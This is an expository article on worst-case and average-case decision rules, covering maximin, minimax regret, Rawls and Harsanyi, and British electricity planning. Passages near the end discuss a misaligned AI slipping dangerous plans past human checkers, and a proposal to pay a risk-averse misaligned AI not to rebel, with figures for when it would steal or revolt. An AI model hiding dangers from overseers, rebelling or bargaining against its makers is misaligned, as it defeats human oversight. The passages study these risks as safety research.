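# Worst-case and average-case objectives for AI over counterfactual scenarios

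## How averages and worst cases rank the same choices

Average-case and worst-case objectives are two rules for scoring an agent's behaviour when the agent does not know which of several possible situations it is in. The average-case rule scores a course of action by its expected utility, the sum of its utilities in each situation weighted by that situation's probability. The worst-case rule scores it by its utility in the situation where it does worst. Both rules predate artificial intelligence. The advice to maximise expected utility dates from the 1700s, and Leonard Savage published a paper on a third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. The choice among them matters for AI systems because the average-case and worst-case rules can recommend opposite actions on the same facts, and because the worst-case recommendation often depends entirely on one extreme or implausible situation.

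### Scenarios, interventions and policies

A scenario is one complete way things might be or might have been, including the weather, the other people involved, the state of the machine and anything else that affects the outcome. Many scenarios just reflect our uncertainty about the actual world. A counterfactual scenario comes from an intervention, in which someone sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would actually have caused that value, and asks what follows.

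The do-operator is the notation for this in causal modelling. A structural causal model contains one assignment per variable, which specifies how that variable gets its value from the others. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), do(X = x) replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the model's graph, this removes the arrows pointing into X.

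Setting a variable is different from observing it. If doctors give a drug mostly to the very ill, learning that a patient received it is evidence that she was very ill. *External Validity* (2015) explains the do operator as giving a treatment uniformly to the whole population, so under do(drug given), receiving the drug is not evidence about anyone's health. Similarly, people press off switches for reasons, so a press ordinarily suggests that something has gone wrong, but not under do(switch pressed).

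A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible series of observations. The utility of policy π in scenario s is u(π, s). If chance remains within a scenario, u is the expected utility in that scenario. The scenario set S contains the scenarios being considered. It is also called an ambiguity set, an uncertainty set or a credal set, and its members are sometimes probability distributions.

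### Three rules and one table

With a probability p(s) for each scenario, the average-case objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

Σₛ p(s) · u(π, s).

The worst-case objective, or maximin, needs no probabilities. It is to choose the π that maximises

minₛ u(π, s), with s ranging over S.

Authors who count costs instead of utilities minimise the largest cost and call the same rule minimax. Minimax regret is a different rule with a confusingly similar name. Regret is the utility of the best policy available in a scenario minus the utility of the policy actually chosen, and the rule is to choose the π that minimises

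maxₛ [ maxᵨ u(ρ, s) − u(π, s) ], with ρ ranging over all available policies.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two give the same choice only in special cases. Decision theorists agree that one action is better than another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in some. Once the worse actions are ruled out, the three rules can choose differently among the rest.

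Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, A and B, and there are three scenarios. The agent observes nothing before choosing, so each action is a complete policy.

| Scenario | Probability | Utility of A | Utility of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Bad | 0.0199 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Freak | 0.0001 | −50 | −49 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 98.8 | 30.0 | 0.0001 | 68.8 |
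| Worst value | | −50 | −49 | 1 | 70 |

The average favours A by a wide margin. The worst-case rule favours B, because −49 is higher than −50. Without the freak scenario, the minima are 40 for A and 30 for B, so the worst-case rule switches to A. Minimax regret favours A with or without that scenario, because choosing A loses at most 1 point relative to B, while choosing B can lose 70 relative to A.

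The table is artificial, but the same pattern occurs in planning. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a "disaster" scenario in which every decision does badly and the decisions hardly differ, so that a tiny improvement in that scenario outweighs substantial improvements in nearly all the others. They do not consider this sensible, and they count it as an advantage of minimax regret that it avoids the problem.

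### Why the freak scenario decides

The minimum does not depend on how likely each scenario is. The freak scenario in the table has a probability of one in ten thousand, but the worst-case ranking would be the same if it were one in a trillion. For the average to rank B first, the freak scenario would need a probability of about 0.986, assuming the ratio between the other two probabilities stayed the same.

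Payoffs outside the worst scenario also don't affect the worst-case ranking. B would still rank above A if A's ordinary payoff rose from 100 to a million.

The third reason concerns the choice of scenarios. Adding a scenario can lower a policy's minimum score but never raise it. A longer list of things that might go wrong therefore tends to lower the scores, and the ranking may end up depending on the most far-fetched scenario. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of scenarios. They prove that when a planner sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the solution, however many the planner listed.

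The problem is sharper when the scenarios are interventions, because there is no natural limit to how far one can imagine pushing a variable. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) studies the prediction of one quantity from several others in a linear model. If the scenario set contains every intervention on the predictors, however large, the worst-case solution is to use only the true causal coefficients. These remain reliable under any such intervention, but on data like the training data they usually predict less well than ordinary least squares, sometimes by a large margin. The error of ordinary least squares, however, can grow without limit under interventions. Real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large, so the paper restricts the set to shifts up to a given strength, which somebody has to choose.

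It is tempting to think that the trouble comes from treating scenarios one at a time, and that a rule built on expectations would behave better. It need not. Let the set contain every probability distribution q over the scenarios, and score a policy by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Then

min over q of Σₛ q(s) · u(π, s) = minₛ u(π, s).

The worst-case expectation over all distributions equals the plain worst case. An expectation is a weighted average, so it cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged, and it equals that value when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst scenario. Anderson and Zachary state the same identity for costs.

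Shrinking the set of distributions can change which action scores higher. Suppose the agent considers every distribution that gives the freak scenario a probability of at most c. For both actions, the least favourable distribution puts c on the freak scenario and the rest on the bad one, so A scores 40 − 90c and B scores 30 − 79c. A scores higher when c is below 10/11, or about 91%. Even a loose cap of 90% is therefore enough to favour A, and B scores higher only if the agent rules out almost no distributions.

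Risk aversion offers another way to get from the average to the worst-case rule. Suppose the figures in the table are payoffs z and the agent maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−kz), where a larger k means a stronger aversion to risk. Anderson and Zachary observe that as k grows, the worst scenario comes to dominate the sum, however improbable it is. With the table's figures, the agent switches from A to B at a k of about 0.14. An agent that averse to risk would refuse a coin toss in which it could lose 5 points, no matter how much it could win. Someone who finds that refusal absurd has a reason to distrust the choice of B as well.

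### What regret repairs

Minimax regret avoids the error in the table because it measures how much the decision matters in each scenario, and the decision hardly matters in the freak scenario. It also has a small advantage in examples that weren't chosen to show one. Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three decisions in two equally likely scenarios. The expected cost was about 0.3286 under minimax regret, compared with 0.3429 under the minimax-cost rule.

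Manski considers a planner who knows only that the mean outcome of each of two treatments lies between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the bounds are 40 and 100 for the first treatment and 45 and 50 for the second. Under maximin, the planner compares the lower bounds and chooses the second treatment. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the first, because its largest possible regret is 50 − 40 = 10, compared with 100 − 45 = 55 for the second. If the planner can split the population, maximin still assigns everyone to the second treatment. Minimax regret assigns 10/65 of the people, about 15 per cent, to the second treatment and the rest to the first, which guards against a large mistake in either direction.

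Minimax regret has a weakness, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can reverse its ranking of the others. Suppose the table also includes an action C, with utility −200 in the ordinary and bad scenarios and 100 in the freak one. Nobody would choose C, whose largest regret is 300. But its availability raises the best achievable utility in the freak scenario to 100, so A's largest regret becomes 150 and B's becomes 149, both in that scenario. Minimax regret now recommends B instead of A, and the freak scenario again determines the choice. The average and maximin avoid this problem because the score they give a policy does not depend on which other options are available.

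### Extreme scenarios and extreme behaviour

People who call a worst-case objective "extreme" may mean that an extreme scenario determines the choice or that the resulting behaviour is extreme, and the first can be true without the second. In the table, the deciding scenario can be as far-fetched as one likes, yet B is an ordinary action that scores 30 points in all but one case in ten thousand. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) raises the first objection in machine learning, that training against a badly chosen set of adversaries can make an agent focus on situations that are unlikely in the real world.

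A worst-case rule can produce extreme behaviour even when no scenario is extreme. Suppose doing nothing has a utility of zero in every scenario, while each available project has even odds of gaining 50 or losing 1, depending on conditions. Every project then has a minimum of −1, so the worst-case rule recommends doing nothing. This is paralysis, where no action beats the baseline because each one does worse than the baseline in some scenario. Excluding implausible scenarios does not help here, because every scenario is plausible.

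The agent can also go to the opposite extreme and take precautions without a sensible limit. Suppose the agent in the table can add safeguards to A, and each unit of safeguard costs 10 points in the ordinary and bad scenarios and gains a tenth of a point in the freak one. Under the worst-case rule, the agent keeps adding safeguards until the bad scenario is as bad as the freak one, at about 8.9 units. By then A's utility has dropped from 100 to about 11 in the ordinary scenario and from 40 to about −49 in the bad one, while rising by less than a point in the freak scenario. A tighter scenario set would fix this problem but not the paralysed agent's, which requires a different baseline, a different way of counting gains, or some use of probabilities.

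### The case for worst-case objectives

This doesn't show that the average is the right rule, because the table came with probabilities, and in many decisions nobody has any worth trusting. Economists call it ambiguity when one can list the possibilities but cannot credibly assign probabilities to them. Manski's example is climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models whose forecasts differ, and nobody has been able to tell from past data which model is best. Averaging the forecasts hides the differences without resolving them. Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the possible futures of hydrogen heating in Britain, which depend on government action, technology and public attitudes. A worst-case rule still gives an answer in such cases, and it guarantees that if the chosen policy's minimum utility is m, its expected utility is at least m under every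 probability distribution on the set.

However, the guarantee is only as good as m. In the table, B guarantees −49 and A guarantees −50. Worst-case rules also conflict with Savage's coherence axioms. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as though it had probabilities and maximised expected utility, so an agent that does not act this way must violate at least one of them. Defenders of worst-case rules reply that axioms about ideal preferences do not help an agent find the probabilities.

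Irreversible harm is another common argument, but on its own it is weaker than it looks. If the freak outcome under A is a catastrophe, it should have a utility far below −50, and the average will then take it into account. With the table's probabilities, the average favors B once A's freak utility falls below about −688,000. Catastrophe is hard for the average to handle because the ranking now depends on the probability of 0.0001. If that probability were ten times smaller, A would be ahead again. Nobody can estimate such a probability by trial and error if the first error rules out any further trials. Cohen and Hutter (2020) have this difficulty in mind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, where they want an agent to avoid kinds of failure that have never occurred and that its designers cannot specify in advance.

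The argument most specific to AI is that an optimiser selects for errors, so errors that are rare among all plans are common among the plans it chooses. Suppose a thousand plans are each worth 10, and a model values 999 of them correctly but mistakenly values one at 500. The model is right about 99.9 per cent of the plans, yet an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate will always pick the one the model got wrong. If the agent instead has several models and scores each plan by its lowest estimate, a plan scores well only when every model rates it highly, so an error in one model is no longer enough to get a plan chosen. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how pessimism reduces overestimation but adds underestimation. This tradeoff is worthwhile when overestimates do the damage, but not when all the models share the same mistake,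 because the lowest estimate is then still wrong, or when one model's estimates are so low that every good plan is rejected.

### Worst cases in the agent and worst cases in research

The objectives above are ones that an agent or planner maximises. For example, Cohen and Hutter's agent compares policies by the lowest expected reward each would earn under any of the agent's most probable models of the world, and chooses the policy for which this is highest. AI safety researchers also use "the worst case" to mean an assumption in their own work. The two uses are independent, so a researcher can assume the worst about a training method and use it to build an agent that maximises an average.

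The forum essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives several reasons for assuming the worst case. One is that something is optimising against you. If a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, proposes plans and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, it will probably find a dangerous plan they miss, even if such plans are rare. Another reason is generality. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every message, though there usually is none, because a method that is secure against an eavesdropper also works without one. A researcher may also concentrate on surprisingly bad situations because extra effort makes the most difference there, or may try to prevent a hundred individually unlikely failures because the outcome is good only if none of them happens.

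The strength of the objection that a scenario is far-fetched depends on the case. Someone who faces an adversary can agree that the dangerous action is rare and still expect it, because a powerful process is selecting for it. The cryptographer can agree that the assumption is unrealistic and keep using it. The objection is strong against an agent with a worst-case objective, because such an agent acts on the far-fetched scenario and does worse in all the others as a result. The essay credits Mary Phuong with a simpler distinction between when to believe that things will go badly and when merely to direct one's efforts at the worlds in which they do.

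Designers can also weigh the worst case when they decide how much to let an AI do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who delegates a risky decision, such as whom to treat, to an AI that may or may not share the designer's objective. The designer restricts what the AI may do and what information it receives, and the model shows which best-case payoffs are attainable at each level of worst-case payoff. The worst-case criterion applies to the designer's decision rather than the AI's. The AI has its own objective, and the worst case is that this objective is misaligned with the designer's.

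How far worst-case assumptions should extend depends on where the optimisation comes from. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* applies this to stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step during training. A misaligned model may work against its overseers, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. The training procedure has no such aim, so if misaligned models are possible but very rare among those it could produce, the relevant question is how rare they are, which is a question about averages.

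## Worst-case rules in human decisions: the original position and electricity planning

Philosophers and economists argued about worst-case rules long before anyone considered building them into AI systems. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people who must agree on the basic principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. He argued that they would judge each proposal by how the worst-off people would fare under it. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would judge it by how people would fare on average. Electricity planners face a similar choice when they decide how much generating capacity to pay for without knowing how much electricity people will need.

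### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

Rawls calls the imagined meeting the original position. The parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", so they don't know their class, race, sex, talents or what they want from life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they do know general facts about psychology, biology and economics. They also know that, whatever their aims turn out to be, they will need Rawls's "primary social goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. In this choice, each position in society is a scenario and each set of institutions is a policy. A party who uses maximin compares institutions by how the least advantaged person does under them. This leads to Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

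Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, describes a different chooser, who assumes an equal chance of taking any of the n places in society and maximises expected utility. That expected utility is

(1/n) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

which is the average utility of the society's members. Suppose three people could live in any of three societies:

| Society | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Average |
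|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Steep | 1 | 10 | 61 | 24 |

Maximin favours Equal. The average favours Steep, where one person has almost nothing.

Rawls's choosers also know less than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires, and is ignorant only of which person she is. Rawls excludes knowledge of people's desires as well because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people form their desires under existing institutions, which may be unjust. His choosers also know nothing particular about their society's population, so they have no list of places in it to assign probabilities to.

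Rawls grants that equal probabilities are reasonable if someone in complete ignorance has to use probabilities, but he objects to using any that don't rest on evidence. Harsanyi replies that a chooser can't avoid them. When someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, her choice implies a probability of at least one half for the result she bets on. He argues that a person who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so.

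Maximin doesn't always imply an absurd probability, although Harsanyi claims it does. Each option has its own worst scenario, so there may be no single set of probabilities that would justify the choice, which is hardly better for maximin's defenders. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios, in which option x costs 4, 3 and 3, option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. The worst-case rule selects x, whose highest cost is 4. But no assignment of probabilities makes x the cheapest on average, because tossing a coin between y and z would have expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than x's in every scenario.

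### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job, so it requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely the crash and however much you want the other job. As in the freak scenario, one unlikely contingency determines the choice. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

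The example depends on which scenarios are included. Harsanyi sets the chance of dying for any other reason at zero. If you add a scenario in which a car kills you in New York, both jobs have death as their worst outcome and maximin no longer favours either. Maximin is still not much use, since adding one everyday risk changes its answer from an absurd one to none at all.

Rawls had a better reply available, because he never claimed that maximin was a good general rule for choice under uncertainty. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that it suits situations with three features:

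- The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

The features support a worst-case rule most strongly when they occur together, and Rawls argues that the original position has all of them. The Chicago case has only one, the unacceptable outcome. Airlines' safety records give a good estimate of the chance of a crash, and the person cares a great deal about the better job. So the reply does answer this example.

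But when Rawls's conditions hold, maximizing expected utility usually leads to the same choice as maximin. Suppose a guaranteed minimum has a utility of 100, and a gamble could lead to 101 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected utility only if the chance of the bad outcome is below 1 in 101. Someone who thinks that chance might be 5 or 50 per cent can refuse on expected utility alone. Harsanyi argues more generally that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it gives up little or no expected utility. In this example, maximin matters only when the chance might be far below 1 per cent and nobody can tell, and the cautious choice then gives up at most one point of utility.

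It is also debatable whether the original position has these features. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions. A party might care little about the difference between 10 and 40 if the figures in the table of societies are incomes. But if they are utilities, they already measure how much people care, so the gain from 10 to 40 is large by definition. Rawls objected to using Harsanyi's utilities here because economists infer them from people's choices among gambles, and he thought a taste for gambling had no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that someone who takes a bad bet to win $1,000 shows how much the $1,000 matters to her.

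Rawls's other defence answered Harsanyi's example of a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer but would gain a few months from the drug. The difference principle appears to require treating the cancer patient because she is worse off. Rawls replied that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions rather than a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi then restated the example as a national policy on scarce medical resources, affecting several hundred thousand people, and asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

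Harsanyi is right that size alone can't matter. A defender of Rawls could still reply that the difference principle ranks people by their share of primary social goods, and health isn't on the list given above. That reply covers the antibiotic example, but not Harsanyi's parallel example about education, because opportunities are on the list. In that example, a society denies gifted students a university place to fund a very slight improvement in the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability.

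Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates two ideas that Harsanyi treats together: maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty and maximin as a standard of fair distribution. He gives reasons for the second that don't depend on the first. This distinction answers the objection about far-fetched scenarios, such as the very unlikely plane crash in the Chicago example. Somebody certainly occupies the worst position in a society, so a person who gives that position priority isn't acting on an unlikely possibility. The distinction doesn't answer the examples about medicine and education, which are about distribution.

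The difference principle has a technical defect that is easy to repair. It ranks two societies equally if the worst-off person does equally well in both, even if everyone else does better in one of them. *Original position arguments* describes the lexical version, which breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off person in each society, then the third, and so on. When there is no tie, this version still gives absolute priority to the worst-off person.

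Maximizing the average can also lead to extreme demands, as in Harsanyi's example of how much one generation should save for the next. Frank Ramsey showed in 1928 that a utilitarian calculation could require people to save well over half the national income. Harsanyi avoided this result by arguing that Ramsey's utility functions overstate what later generations gain, since inventions can make old investments useless and inherited wealth may not make people happier. The difference principle, by contrast, requires no net saving if technology makes later generations richer anyway, because saving takes from the poorer generation. Rawls avoided that result by assuming that the parties care about their descendants.

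### How two scenarios set Britain's electricity capacity

Electricity planners use a worst-case rule for a more practical reason. Public decisions affect the fortunes of private firms, and a fixed procedure without contestable probabilities looks impartial. Anderson and Zachary examine the 2015 capacity report of National Grid ESO, then the operator of Great Britain's electricity system. It recommended how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The planners had five core scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter or a different level of renewable generation. The cost of securing x megawatts in scenario i was

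Cᵢ(x) = £17,000 × EEUᵢ(x) + £49,000 × x.

Expected energy unserved (EEU) is the demand, in megawatt-hours, that the system is expected to fail to meet over the winter. In any one scenario, another megawatt is worth buying if it prevents more than about 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand (49,000 divided by 17,000).

The report used minimax regret, which planners call least worst regret. The answer was 47.8 gigawatts, and Anderson and Zachary show that two of the 19 scenarios determined it. Unserved energy falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises, at a rate λ. If d is the chosen capacity minus the best capacity for a given scenario, the regret in that scenario works out as

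R(d) = £49,000 × [ d + (exp(−λd) − 1)/λ ].

Regret is zero when d is zero and rises in both directions, exponentially for a shortfall and almost linearly for a large surplus. As the planner adds capacity, regret falls in the scenario with the greatest need and rises in the one with the least. Every other scenario's best capacity lies between the best capacities for these two, so the maximum regret is lowest where the regrets in these two scenarios are equal. That point is above the midpoint between their best capacities because a shortfall costs more than a surplus of the same size.

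The planners could therefore have rewritten the other 17 scenarios without changing the recommendation, provided none became more extreme than the two at the ends. The rule based on costs instead of regrets would have depended on only one scenario, which had higher costs than all the others at every level of capacity, so the planners would have bought what was best for that one. A closer analysis in 2017 found that year's recommendation robust, but in 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Someone who wants more power stations only has to get a more demanding scenario onto the list, without persuading anyone that it is likely.

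### A rejected project that changes the result

Bidders can also influence a minimax regret decision through the list of options. National Grid used least worst regret as part of its yearly decision on which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary illustrate the danger with three projects whose combined cost is the sum of their individual costs, where a negative cost is a profit.

| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
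|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

If only X and Y are available, the planner builds both, with a largest regret of 1. If Z is also available, the planner builds only Y, with a largest regret of 2, so adding Z removes X from the plan even though Z isn't built. This happens because Z changes the best choice in scenario C. Without Z, the best choice there is Y alone, at a cost of −2. With Z, it is Y and Z together, at a cost of −4, so the regret of building X and Y in that scenario rises from 1 to 3. A competitor of X's owner therefore has a reason to submit Z. A planner who gave the scenarios equal probabilities would build X and Y in either case, because the expected cost of each project doesn't depend on the others.

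Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single cheapest one in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable artificial option. They also prove that a rule based on a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets can be immune to irrelevant options only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, which is an average-case objective.

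They suggest measuring each option against the median outcome in a scenario instead of the best one. One artificial option with an extreme cost has little effect on a median, so the general method for rigging the result fails. But regret can still depend on a project that the planner rejects. Anderson and Zachary report such a case for regret measured against the mean, which equals the median when project costs are additive, as they are here.

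To handle extreme scenarios, they propose letting planners say which scenarios are less likely than others without giving numbers. For example, planners might attach each extreme scenario to a core scenario and require it to be no more likely than that one. In the earlier table of actions A and B, the freak scenario could then be at most as likely as the bad one. The least favourable probabilities would be one half for each, so A scores −5, B scores −9.5, and the worst-case rule chooses A. This method requires planners to judge relative likelihoods, which they had hoped to avoid.

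### From the average to the minimum

The average and worst-case rules are the two ends of a continuous scale. Consider again the risk-averse agent that maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−kz) for payoffs z. For any gamble there is a certain payoff that this agent values equally. Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving gives

M = −(1/k) · ln Σₛ pₛ · exp(−k·zₛ).

This is the soft minimum. When k is close to zero, M is close to the average. To see what happens when k is large, let z* be the lowest payoff and p* its probability. The sum includes the term p*·exp(−kz*), and none of its exponentials is larger than exp(−kz*), so the sum lies between p*·exp(−kz*) and exp(−kz*). Taking logarithms and dividing by −k gives

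z* ≤ M ≤ z* + ln(1/p*)/k.

As k grows, the last term shrinks to zero and M approaches the lowest payoff, as long as p* is above zero. For actions A and B in the earlier table, the soft minimum is:

| k | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.8 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 98.3 | 30.0 |
| 0.05 | 91.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.1 | 41.8 | 27.6 |
| 0.2 | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −40.8 | −39.8 |
| 10 | −49.1 | −48.1 |

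If the freak scenario were ten thousand times less likely, at one in a hundred million, the agent would switch from A to B at a k of about 0.25 instead of 0.14. The probability affects the switching point only through its logarithm, because the payoff enters the objective through an exponential, so making a disaster much less likely does little to reduce its influence.

The soft minimum is also a worst case over probability distributions, with a penalty:

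M = min over q of [ Σₛ q(s)·zₛ + (1/k) · KL(q, p) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q departs from the original p. The penalty keeps q close to p when k is small, but it almost disappears when k is very large, so q can then put all its weight on the worst scenario.

Economists who criticised Rawls said that his parties would have to be infinitely risk-averse. As risk aversion increases without limit, maximising expected utility approaches choosing the option with the best worst case. But this result assumes that the chooser has probabilities for the outcomes. If the parties in the original position have none, they can't calculate an expected value, and infinite risk aversion doesn't accurately describe how they choose.

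### Rules in between

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for people whose evidence is too thin to support probabilities. They pick a weight α between 0 and 1 and score each option by

α · (best utility) + (1 − α) · (worst utility).

With α at zero, this is maximin. In the table of actions, A scores higher than B once α exceeds 1/71, or about 1.4 per cent, so a very small amount of optimism is enough to keep the freak scenario from determining the choice.

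Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and worst cases. An option that pays 100 in one scenario and 0 in 99 others gets the same score as an option that pays 100 in 99 scenarios and 0 in one. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains that this follows from some plausible conditions. One is that it doesn't matter which scenario has which payoff. Another is that merging two scenarios doesn't change which option is better if each option pays the same in both. Together with consistent preferences and a weak requirement to prefer better payoffs, these conditions leave only the best and worst cases to matter, so someone who gives up on probabilities altogether has no way to count the scenarios in the middle. The conditions become contradictory if one adds that an option is better when it does at least as well in every scenario and better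 in some.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps the probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Order the utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. The value of an option is

u₁ + Σᵢ r(Pᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n,

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. The chooser starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of getting it. If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = 0 for every P below 1, only the minimum counts. Conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, is another special case.

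If r(P) = P², an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth 25, so the person would prefer a certain 30. But a scenario with a probability of 0.0001 gets a weight of only about 0.0002, and action A is worth 97.6 compared with 30.0 for action B. Unlike the soft minimum, this rule allows a person to be quite cautious about a coin toss without a one-in-ten-thousand scenario determining the choice. With r(P) = Pᵐ, the exponent m would have to reach about 24,000 before B was worth more than A.

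People's choices give some support to a rule of this kind. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both preferences maximise expected utility. With r(P) = P², both preferences follow if, for example, $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million. This explains the choices but doesn't prove they are rational.

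In the original position, risk weighting leads to a view between those of Rawls and Harsanyi. If the chooser has an equal chance of being each of three people and r(P) = P², the worst-off person gets a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best-off 1/9. Equal then scores 10, Mixed 14.4 and Steep 10.7, so the chooser takes Mixed, which neither maximin nor the average selects. Buchak reached a similar conclusion in 2017, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a principle that gives the least advantaged greater weight without maximising their position.

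### Reasons for attending to the worst case

Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), separates two reasons for giving extra weight to bad scenarios. Ambiguity-averse people can't assign sharp probabilities, so they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk-avoidant people give bad scenarios more weight even when they know the probabilities. If the parties in the original position learn that they have an equal chance of every place in society, ambiguity no longer gives them a reason for caution, but risk avoidance still does. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold those views. She also shows that either foundation can support giving worst cases more weight without ignoring other cases.

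The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the rule for government regulation in *Maximin*. He thinks it is generally a bad idea there because it is likely to reduce well-being, but describes four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable but so bad that preventing them may be worthwhile in expected value.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty, where they can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.
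- The distribution has a fat tail, so very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

Apart from Knightian uncertainty, most of these are cases where an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might support the same precautions. Even under Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein sees a difficulty when the precautions are very expensive or would eliminate very large gains. A new technology may offer an unlikely "miracle" as well as an unlikely disaster, and maximin gives no weight to the miracle. Without any probabilities, a regulator can still ask how much worse one worst case is than the other and how much she would give up to avoid it. If the worst cases are nearly the same and the possible gains are very different, she has little reason to follow maximin.

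### Risk-averse AI

Some proposals for AI safety use risk aversion without adopting maximin. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them, ideally with the utility function 1 − exp(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars. People could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of gaining enormous resources, and the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise. It gets nothing if it rebels and fails, or if it cooperates and people don't pay. The AI prefers to cooperate if the promised payment is about $394, because its utility can never exceed 1 however much it seizes.

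Maximin wouldn't have this effect, because the worst outcome is $0 whether the AI rebels or cooperates, so the rule doesn't favour either. Forethought's AI cooperates because of the difference between 51 and 50 per cent, and Forethought points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. Too much risk aversion is also harmful. If the AI could steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, it would still prefer the 51 per cent chance of $394 at an α of 0.01, but it would steal at any α above about 0.07. The proposal also fails if the AI is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid. In the forum discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, the proposal's proponents said they were unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse.

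Clatterbuck and colleagues ask instead whose attitude to risk an AI assistant should have when it acts for someone. It could copy the user's attitude, or its developers could set or limit it as they would for a tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on people who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about gaining the best ones. An assistant for such a person would give bad outcomes extra weight, but it could still book the flight to Chicago.

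## Planning against the worst model of the world

Rawls's parties choose once, as do the people in most of the examples above. An AI system usually acts many times, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next. If nobody knows exactly how the world will respond, a worst-case planner has to work out what could go wrong at every step. The usual method finds the worst case for each step separately, so it can combine parts of several possible worlds into one that is worse than any of them.

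### From one model to a set of models

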